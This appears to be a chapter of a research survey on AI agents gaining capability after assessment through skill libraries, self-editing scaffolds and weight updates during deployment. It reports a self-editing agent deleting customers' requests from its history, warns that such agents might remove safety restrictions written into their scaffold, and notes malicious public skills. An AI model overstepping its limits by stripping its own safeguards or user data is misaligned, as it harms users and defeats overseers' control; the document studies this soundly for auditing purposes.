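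SkillsBench contains 87 tasks in which an agent works in a sealed computing environment and a fixed script checks whether it passed. The agent gets only the task in the *no-skills* condition, and also gets skills that people selected and reviewed in the *curated* condition. Li and colleagues ran both conditions on 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The normalized gain is about 25%, close to the best memory result on Continual Learning Bench, though the tasks are very different.

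One task is to analyze hedge funds' holdings from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No model succeeded unaided, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with a skill that documents the SEC's data interface, the structure of the filings and a way to compare quarters. On 13 other tasks, curated skills lowered the pass rate by up to 7.4 percentage points, often because the skill prescribed an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked. The five tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for tasks with short or medium-length skills.

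In the *self-written* condition, one session of the agent reads the task and writes skills for it but has instructions not to solve it. A fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills. Li and colleagues ran this condition on three combinations (pass rates in %):

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
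| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The researchers read a sample of the runs to find out why. In ten of the twelve runs they checked with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened the self-written skills. In Claude Code, the skills were written and the task solved in the same run, and on one task, writing the skills used up the run before the solver had produced anything.

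Some agents opened the skill and repeated its mistakes. For a task about a 3D scan, the skill's writer had said that the coordinates were in millimetres, so the solver converted the units and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The team later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the task was ambiguous.

An agent that ignores a file should do about as well as one that never had it, so unopened files explain the lack of a gain but not a loss of 11 points. Missing runs could account for about three points at most, which leaves most of the loss with Codex and Gemini CLI unexplained.

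The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026, reported a much smaller loss from self-written skills, averaging 1.3 points over five combinations. In that version, a single agent wrote down what it thought it needed to know, then solved the task in the same session with its notes still available. The later version adds a handover between writing and solving, and uses newer models and a slightly different set of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The February figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of an agent writing itself instructions first, and it suggests roughly no gain.

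### The documents or the tools

In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found almost the same result for investment work. They gave agents tasks such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash, and graded each answer from 0 to 1. Across eight models, the mean score was 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with curated skills and 0.371 with self-written ones. The 0.162 gain from curated skills is well outside the margin of error, but the 0.005 gain from self-written skills could be chance.

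The agents had at most 12 turns to write their skills, reload them and answer, and they used twice as many tokens as agents without skills. In a smaller follow-up with four models, where the scaffold no longer cut off long documents, self-written skills produced a gain of 0.039, but human-written documents still beat them by 0.066. Bek and colleagues say self-written skills might do better if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks, but they did not try this.

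Their main question was which part of a curated skill does the work. Agents that got only the documents scored 0.422, and agents that got only the software tools scored 0.561. Tools alone thus did better than the full package. Reading documents takes turns that the agent could have spent calculating, and on the market-crash task the score fell from 0.469 with tools alone to 0.281 with both. (The full package also made agents call the tools in a more roundabout way, which may explain part of the difference.)

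Documents did help agents identify a portfolio's risks, raising the score from 0.023 to 0.382, while tools made almost no difference. But the document contains the four labels that the grading script accepts, so some of that gain comes from knowing the expected vocabulary. When the researchers corrected their grading scripts, the gain from curated skills on this task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 among the six models that ran reliably. The overall gain for those models fell only from 0.218 to 0.192.

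Skills can add two different things to a model. A document can supply a method or convention the model didn't know, while a script can do a calculation the model can't do reliably by itself, even if it understands the method well.

### Skills distilled from checked successes

Chalef and colleagues tested skills that come from experience. Claude Opus 5.5, running at its maximum reasoning effort, acted as the teacher and attempted every task in three sets: the 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, a set of programming tasks and 625 office administration tasks. Each benchmark's checker marked the results, and Zep's compiler turned the successful attempts into skills. Three cheaper models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) then did the same tasks with and without the skills.

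All 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and task set improved, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. On the banking tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort rose from 21.1% to 36.6%, while the teacher scored 57.2%. A company was testing its own product, but the comparison is careful because both conditions ran at the same time on the same tasks and the researchers froze the skills beforehand.

The gain on each banking task depended heavily on how reliably the teacher could solve it. The teacher attempted each task four times. Performance improved by an average of 17.0 points on the 40 tasks it solved every time, 5.0 points on the 27 it solved sometimes, and 0.6 points on the 30 it never solved. The 40 tasks it always solved account for about four fifths of the total improvement.

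Most of this gain comes from passing on known solutions, and some of it may come only from supplying tool names. A few of the bank's tools don't appear in the agent's list, and their names end in numbers that the agent can't guess, so without the skills it must find them in the bank's documents. The skills include those names, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of having the names from the benefit of having the procedure.

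Some evidence suggests that skills improve performance on held-out tasks. The cheaper models gained 2.0 to 5.6 points even on the office tasks that the teacher had failed, perhaps from skills for other tasks. In an earlier experiment, Chalef and colleagues compiled skills from one group of office tasks and tested them on 152 others. Four combinations gained 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the others showed no clear effect.

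The result was much stronger in ALFWorld, a household simulation, where a small model, Qwen3-8B, learned from its own runs. The model played 204 training games, and Zep compiled 22 skills from them. With these skills, its success rate in rooms it had not seen rose from 42.8% to 75.4%. Every prompt in that test contained a worked example of the same type of task, even when the game involved a different type. When each prompt instead contained an example that matched the game, the model started at 74.6% and reached 82.8%. Much of the larger gain therefore came from instructions that a better prompt would also have supplied. The training and test games also shared the same six types of task, so the test measured only whether the model could do familiar kinds of chore in new rooms.

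ALFWorld helps explain why self-written skills fail in SkillsBench and compiled ones succeed here. A stronger teacher can't be the only reason, because in ALFWorld the runs came from the same small model that later used the skills. Zep's compiler also had a record of steps that had already worked, while the writer in SkillsBench had read the task but never tried to solve it, so nothing could correct a wrong guess about units. I expect that working from tested steps matters more than the strength of the teacher, but none of these studies compares the two ways of writing skills on the same tasks with the same model.

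### Finding the right skill among thousands

In SkillsBench the right skill is already in the folder. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, took that help away in stages. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions (pass rates in %):

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
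| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Curated skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Search over the collection, curated skills included | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Search over the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude's gain shrinks from 20 points to 3. Qwen3.5 ends slightly below its baseline, and Kimi K2.5 ends at 19.8%, below its baseline of 21.8%.

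Much of the loss occurs before any search. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it opened all the curated ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were added. Searching introduces more errors, since even the best method, which let the agent write its own queries, look at the results and try again, found only 65.5% of the curated skills in its top five results. With the curated skills removed, Claude opened any skill in only 16% of runs.

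Liu and colleagues also object that SkillsBench's curated skills fit their tasks too closely. For a task to find flood days at river stations, three skills supply the data interface, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which is nearly the whole solution. Li and colleagues prohibit skills that contain a task's answers or exact commands, and they check for leaks. But a skill can follow those rules and still cover exactly the steps that one task needs, so both accounts can be true. Li and colleagues call their own set optimistic because its skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, while public skills average 6.2.

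An agent can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills it finds. Liu and colleagues had it read the retrieved skills, attempt the task once without being told whether it had succeeded, and then write a new version for that task. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the curated skills were in the collection, but had no effect when they weren't. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test not designed around skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with adapted ones. The extra attempt may account for part of the gain from adapting them. With this model, a gain of about 3 or 4 points is more realistic for an agent that has to find its own skills in a public collection.

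### Capability that arrives by installation

An agent can also gain a skill without any experience of its own if someone copies a folder into its library, where the next session can use it. This doesn't involve the system's update rule, so even an assistant that isn't a learning system can drift this way. In the bank study, exchanging notes between Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same effect, and the skill format makes such exchanges routine.

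Skills can greatly raise the pass rate on a particular task. On a SkillsBench task in detecting network intrusions, the pass rate across all 18 combinations rose from zero without skills to 81.5% with them. An evaluator who tested those models without the skill would have concluded that they could not do the task. Skills can also lift a weaker model above a stronger one. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of SkillsBench attempts with curated skills, while GLM 5.1, a stronger model in the same scaffold, passed 32.7% without them. If a developer tests its cheaper models less thoroughly because they are weaker, giving them a library compiled from a stronger model's work undermines that reasoning.

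A skill's effect depends on the system that receives it, so testing each skill once before it spreads would not show its effect on every system. The same curated skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Claude Code and by 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Across all combinations of model and scaffold, the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Skills are easier for assessors to inspect than changes to the weights because skills are files. Assessors can list what a system has installed and check whether two systems have the same library. It is harder to establish where a skill came from. Zep keeps a version of each skill with links to the runs that support it, but agents load a version without those links. Within Zep's service, only a human can publish a skill from one customer's agent to another part of the same organisation, and the receiving library applies its own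 admission rules to the copy. A public collection may have no such checks. Chalef and colleagues cite a study that found 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones.

A list of installed skills is also incomplete for an agent that searches a public collection while it works. The agent can draw on any skill in the collection, which changes even when no one modifies the agent. The collection grew by 33,692 skills on 7 April 2026, the busiest day in Li and colleagues' data.

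## Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A skill gives an agent new text to read but doesn't change its scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can edit it. Several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolds, and the agents' scores on programming tests have risen, sometimes steeply. Much of the improvement comes from repairing a crude starting scaffold, and it is usually smaller on tasks that weren't used to choose the edits.

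### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the system that much of the later work starts from. Where the original, purely theoretical Gödel machine had to prove that a change to its code would help, this one tries the change on a benchmark. The search begins with a single coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and an editor that can only view or overwrite whole files. An archive holds this agent and its descendants. Each of the 80 rounds has five steps:

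1. **Pick** a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose** a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the record of a task it failed and the benchmark's hidden tests, then describes one general improvement.
3. **Edit** the code. The parent receives that description as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
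4. **Test** the child on the benchmark.
5. **Keep** the child in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

The odds of picking agent i depend on the share of tasks it solved, α, and its number of working children, n:

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a value of 0.5. With four children its value drops to 0.1, and with ten it falls slightly below 0.047, the value of an agent with no children that solves only 20% of its tasks. The search therefore occasionally returns to weak agents that have no children. This helped on one of the benchmarks, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

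The agent can rewrite only the code it uses for programming tasks. It can't change its model's weights, the benchmark, the diagnosing model, or the rules for picking parents and keeping children. Editing its own code is also a programming task, so a better editing tool improves the next round of edits. In the update rule, part of U is inside the scaffold and changes with it.

### Where the gains came from

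The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in an open-source Python project. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the starting agent solved 20.0% and the best descendant 50.0%, measured on at most 200 of the tasks. To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on 10 tasks, then tested those that could still edit code on 50 more, and only the top performers on another 140. One run still took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The first 60 tasks all came from two projects, Django and Sphinx.

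The other benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 programming exercises in six languages. The agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used to guide the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. If it did equally well on those 50 in both evaluations, it solved about 29% of the other 175, a gain of roughly 14 points, compared with 24 points on the 50.

The best agents could view files by line and replace a single passage instead of a whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, which costs more per task. To find out what drove the improvement, the team ran weaker versions of the search:

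| Version of the search | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the highest scorer as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, builds only on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive mattered most, because without it the search made almost no progress. When the unimproved starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where earlier edits make later ones better, accounts for the other 11. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for Polyglot (a mean of 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3), so it's hard to judge how much of the SWE-bench differences is due to luck.

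Zhang and colleagues also kept the best agents' scaffolds fixed and changed the underlying model. The SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The Polyglot scaffold barely helped other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as transfer too, but each gain is only about three exercises out of 225.

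Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all six languages.

These scores are dated because the models are several generations old and OpenAI has since stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability. The experiment is still useful for its controls, which few later studies match.

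### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed attempt, which may have failed for reasons specific to the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) adds two comparisons. The first compares an agent's attempts at two different tasks to look for a recurring weakness. The second compares attempts at the same task by two agents from separate branches of the archive. The agent that failed studies the other's attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code, without copying the other agent's code. Both use records already in the archive, so they need no extra test runs.

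Comparing failed tasks can help locate a fault in the scaffold, as it can in any machine. Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of the scaffold, any of which could be at fault. If a second failed task also depends on eight parts, three of them shared with the first, and a single fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those three. Liu and colleagues develop this reasoning into a proof and a simulation, but both assume that comparing failures improves the diagnosis. When they set that improvement to zero, the simulated benefit disappears.

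The real experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, and a budget of 24 edits and 200 test runs. The rival was the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the Darwin version that picks parents by how well their descendants did. Both searches started from the same scaffold (scores in %):

| Test | Model | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, search tasks | Qwen3.6 | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
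| SWE-bench Verified, search tasks | Qwen3.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the Polyglot search | Qwen3.6 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the Polyglot search | Qwen3.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model replaced | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with the model replaced | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 |

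The Polyglot search raised the Polyglot score by 42 points, and the resulting agent did just as well on the full set of exercises (93.3%). The same scaffold gained 10 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13 on Multilingual, which involve larger codebases or other kinds of project. These gains are still substantial, but each is less than a third of the gain on Polyglot.

The lead over the Huxley version is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified it is three tasks out of 60, and the researchers acknowledge that they could afford few repeat runs. One of their controls also adds to the doubt. When they removed the comparison between agents but kept the comparison between tasks, the search reached 74.6% on Polyglot, below the 77.9% of the Huxley version, which has neither comparison.

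DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 30-point gain may be due as much to the starting scaffold as to the search. DeepSeek is the stronger model, yet it began far behind Qwen3.6, probably because the starting scaffold suited it badly. If so, part of the gain came from correcting that poor fit.

### How much is fitted to the benchmark

A search of this kind tests dozens of agents on the same tasks and returns the highest scorer. Some of that agent's lead is luck, and some of its edits may help only with those tasks. Scoring the winner on fresh tasks removes both effects, and several studies from 2026 do so. *HarnessCompass*, for example, uses 50 SWE-bench tasks for its search and keeps 450 for the final score.

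Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran each search twelve times. They used separate sets of tasks to predict which edits were worth testing, to steer the search and to score the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the score. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had each model rewrite the scaffold it was running on, starting from 49 lines of code and learning from five benchmarks at once. Their scores on held-out tasks, in %, were:

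| Study | Model | Held-out test | Start | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot | 57.4 | 65.2 |
| Darzi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ (short Python exercises) | 82.3 | 86.6 |
| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Polyglot | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Darzi and colleagues | GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three models | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
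| Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of five benchmarks | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Xu | GLM-5.3 | Average of five benchmarks | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Xu | GLM-5.3-Flash | Average of five benchmarks | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of five benchmarks | 46.5 | 37.2 |

The clear gains are between 4 and 8 points. Wang and colleagues found no gain, and they also tested whether repeated attempts could explain earlier successes. When all 89 tasks were available for both search and scoring, five successive scaffolds together solved 79.0% of them, while five attempts with the unchanged scaffold solved 82.0%. However, their search was short, and a better scaffold may not help much on Terminal-Bench, because a shell tool and a brief prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

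Where the edits did help in Xu's results, they brought GPT-5.6 Sol level with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models (60.6% against 59.6%), and GLM-5.3 level with Claude Code. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. Its average on five further benchmarks not used in the search rose from 58.5% to 70.9%, but almost all of that increase came from BrowseComp-Plus, where its score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting scaffold passed enormous search results to the model until the run aborted, and the new one truncated the results. The other four benchmarks improved by 1.6 points on average, which could be chance.

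Engineers who build commercial scaffolds fixed such defects long ago, so a self-editing agent that starts from a commercial product would probably gain less on familiar kinds of work.

The edits can also do lasting damage. GPT-5.6 Luna added a routine that deleted old parts of the conversation, including customers' requests, to save space. This made its runs longer. Luna mistook the extra length for pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In a later phase of the experiment, a new rule in GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold made a whole category of assistant tasks impossible, and the score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. Xu's loop accepts any version that runs, without checking whether it scores better than the last.

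### One model in two scaffolds

Scaffolds can matter more than the small gains on programming tests suggest. The most striking evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for one model in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

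GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the alternative. Those runs used different amounts of reasoning, but the gap was also large at equal settings, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6% at the highest setting and 54.8% and 99.9% one setting lower. With OpenAI's context management, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's context management was also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the highest setting.

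OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with two settings enabled. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower figure came from the standard scaffold.

Astra's results show how much a score can change while the weights stay fixed, and therefore how much an agent might gain by editing its own scaffold. They aren't an example of self-improvement, because humans designed both scaffolds.

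Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested how much of that room agents can use on their own. Their agents played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and could rewrite their notes, skills, tools and other parts of the scaffold during play. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 with one it could edit, on the same budget of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When they could edit only their notes, the two models scored 59.3 and 25.9, so the new tools and skills contributed a good deal. One tool compared successive images of the game to find what had changed.

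Claude did worse on four of the 25 games. Each agent adapted to a single game and was scored on that game, so the experiment did not measure general skill. But an agent that works in one company for months could adapt its scaffold to that company in much the same way.

### Mostly a way of developing agents

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold causes capability drift only if it keeps doing so after the assessment. If the developer freezes the best version before testing it, releasing that version is like releasing any other fixed system.

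Nearly all the published work concerns agents still in development. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their agents, and the Mendel experiments ran in sealed containers with no network access. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which supplied the method that Wang's team tested on Terminal-Bench, describes itself as a controlled research prototype. Engineers still write most scaffolds, according to Xu.

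Claude Code is the commercial product that comes closest to rewriting its own scaffold. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, note that Claude Code has written much of the code for its own later versions, with human review. This is AI-assisted development, and every version is still a release that somebody can test. The examples of agents that edit their scaffold during use come from research. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which starts with a minimal scaffold and extends it while working on a software problem.

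If such a loop ran in a product, its safety restrictions and the tests that select its edits would both need protection. The agent might delete restrictions written into its scaffold, so Xu recommends keeping safeguards in code that it can't modify. Corrupted tests can also steer the loop towards harmful changes.

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. He reasons that fixed weights eventually limit the system, but that its behaviour can change a lot before it reaches that limit. He proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores at least support the premise that an unchanged model can perform very differently.

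A log of scaffold changes would be enough to track capability drift only if the weights stayed fixed. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the model revises its scaffold, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to suit the new scaffold, and the retrained model makes the next revision.

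## Systems whose weights change after release

An agent that edits its notes or scaffold still produces every answer with the weights that evaluators tested. Training those weights after release can change the answer to any question, including questions unrelated to the new training. It may also improve the model more broadly than notes do. In the best controlled comparison so far, a small model got better at unfamiliar puzzles when its weights changed, but not when it only kept notes. That training depended on a stronger model as teacher.

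### What happens to the new weights

*Test-time training* means updating a model's weights using data built from the task at hand. In many designs, the software discards the update after the task and restores the assessed snapshot, so the system doesn't drift. But evaluators who tested the system without this extra training may have underestimated what it can do on a single hard problem.

A company can also use the new weights for only one user or organisation. Datawizz (2026), a start-up, announced such a service in January. If a support worker edits a reply the model suggested, the edit becomes training data, and a ticket that the customer reopens counts as a bad outcome. New versions must pass tests on recent traffic before release. The announcement doesn't report any measured effect.

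Or it can merge updates from many users into one shared model, as Cursor does with Composer.

These arrangements can use the same training step, and research is making them harder to tell apart. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment. Some methods turn the reasoning from one task into a small lasting memory, and others add a periodic "sleep" phase that moves recent experience into the model's weights.

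### One training step

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The *gradient* of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. One step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$w_{n+1} = w_n - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_n, e_n)$$

Here e is the experience that supplies the training data, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a model with one weight, w, predicts taxi fares as w dollars per mile, and w is 2. A three-mile ride costs $9, but the model predicts $6. With squared error, the loss is 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18. The prediction rises to $6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. More steps on the same ride bring w close to 3.

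Training a language model adjusts its billions of weights to reduce a loss, which usually measures how low a probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The training data can come from very little material. For example, software can turn a grid puzzle's three worked examples into dozens by rotating and reflecting them.

Some experimental models have such a step built in. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes a small network inside a language model whose "fast weights" take one gradient step for each token to store information about the text so far. The updates are slow because each has to wait for the one before. According to *Transformer*, Google's Titans design similarly pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that updates its weights when the input is surprising.

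Changing all the weights of a big model is expensive, so most of the experiments below use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000 weights, or 1.6% as many as W. The trained tables together form an *adapter*. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and its size to that of a short phone video. Because adapters are so small, one server can hold one base model and a separate adapter for each customer.

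The adapter takes part in the calculation for every input, so the model's behaviour can still change while W is frozen. Freezing W does make the change reversible, because an operator can delete the adapter and return to the assessed weights. Barez's concern that nobody can reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights therefore applies less to adapters, though deleting an adapter also removes everything useful it had learned.

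### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose the taxi model has learned a fare of $3 a mile and then trains only on rides from a second city, where fares are $1 a mile. Its weight moves to 1, and it now predicts $3 for the first city's $9 ride. Training didn't correct this error because the new data included no rides from the first city. Language models have far more weights, but many tasks depend on the same ones, so these models can lose old abilities in the same way. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

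IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups. *Replay* mixes old examples into the new training data. *Regularization* limits how far important weights can move, as in elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method from 2017. Other methods add capacity for each new skill. Replay isn't always enough. For example, training the taxi model on equal numbers of rides from both cities would leave it at $2 a mile, which is wrong in both, so it needs a second weight.

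*Beyond Update Counts* (2026) recommends checking whether an updated model learned the new information immediately (acquisition), still has it later (retention) and has kept its unrelated behaviour unchanged (locality). Locality matters most for a safety assessment because training may weaken refusals, and narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The experiments below mostly measure acquisition and retention.

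### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lets a model decide what to train on. The model reads new material and writes a *self-edit*, which contains training data, settings for the training run, or both. Software trains an adapter as the self-edit specifies and tests the updated model. If the update helped, the model is trained on that self-edit so that it learns to write better ones. The team chose this method after training with more standard kinds of reinforcement learning proved unstable.

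SEAL's best-known result involves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of the ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. SEAL used a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For these puzzles, the model made each self-edit by choosing from a set of options, such as whether to rotate or resize the examples, what learning rate to use and how many times to go through the data.

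Zweiger and colleagues used 11 puzzles for training and 8 for testing. They included only puzzles that the model could solve after test-time training with the best settings people had found. The model wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to a correct answer. The figure was 20% before the model had learned to write self-edits, and zero with no change to the weights. The settings that people had designed scored 100%, which is expected because the team had used settings of that kind to select the puzzles.

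An October 2026 column in Mint, an Indian newspaper, said the model went from solving none of the puzzles to solving over 70% of them, but that figure is the share of self-edits that succeeded. With five self-edits per puzzle, the 29 successes could have come from as few as six of the eight puzzles or from all of them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to choose sensible training settings for puzzles known to respond to such training. It doesn't measure how often weight training would help on ARC puzzles in general, and the model chose worse settings than people had.

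A second experiment is stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-7B read encyclopedia passages, wrote out their implications and trained on what it had written. It then answered questions without seeing the passages (accuracy in %):

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
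| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the text alone taught the model almost nothing, but training on several restatements of it helped considerably. After SEAL training, the material the model wrote was at least as useful as material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model at the time.

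These questions were about the passages the model had just studied, so the gain is in knowledge, not general skill. In a further test, the team updated the model on one passage after another and tested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but never collapsed. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so replay or regularization might improve this result.

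SEAL is further from a deployable product than its name suggests. Scoring a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds and requires questions with known answers about every passage, which a system in ordinary use rarely has. The model also controls only part of its update rule. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, whereas SEAL's model supplies data and settings to a training procedure that people set in advance.

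### Training on a single hard problem

Test-time training can also target a single problem that needs solving only once. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to open problems in mathematics and to programming competitions. Its method, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts at the problem, a program scores them, and one training step updates a rank-32 adapter. The researchers keep the best solution found. A run costs about $500.

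Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but here only the best attempt counts. TTT-Discover therefore decides how strongly to encourage or discourage attempt i from its score R like this (a further term, left out here, keeps the model close to its original behaviour):

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R}} - 1$$

If three attempts score 0, 1 and 2, and β is 2, a simple method that subtracts the average score would give −1, 0 and +1. The formula gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training discourages even the average attempt and concentrates on the best one. The software also starts many new attempts from good earlier solutions.

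The control was the same model with frozen weights and the same total of 25,600 attempts. Some of the results were:

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Frozen weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul program on an H100 chip (microseconds, lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
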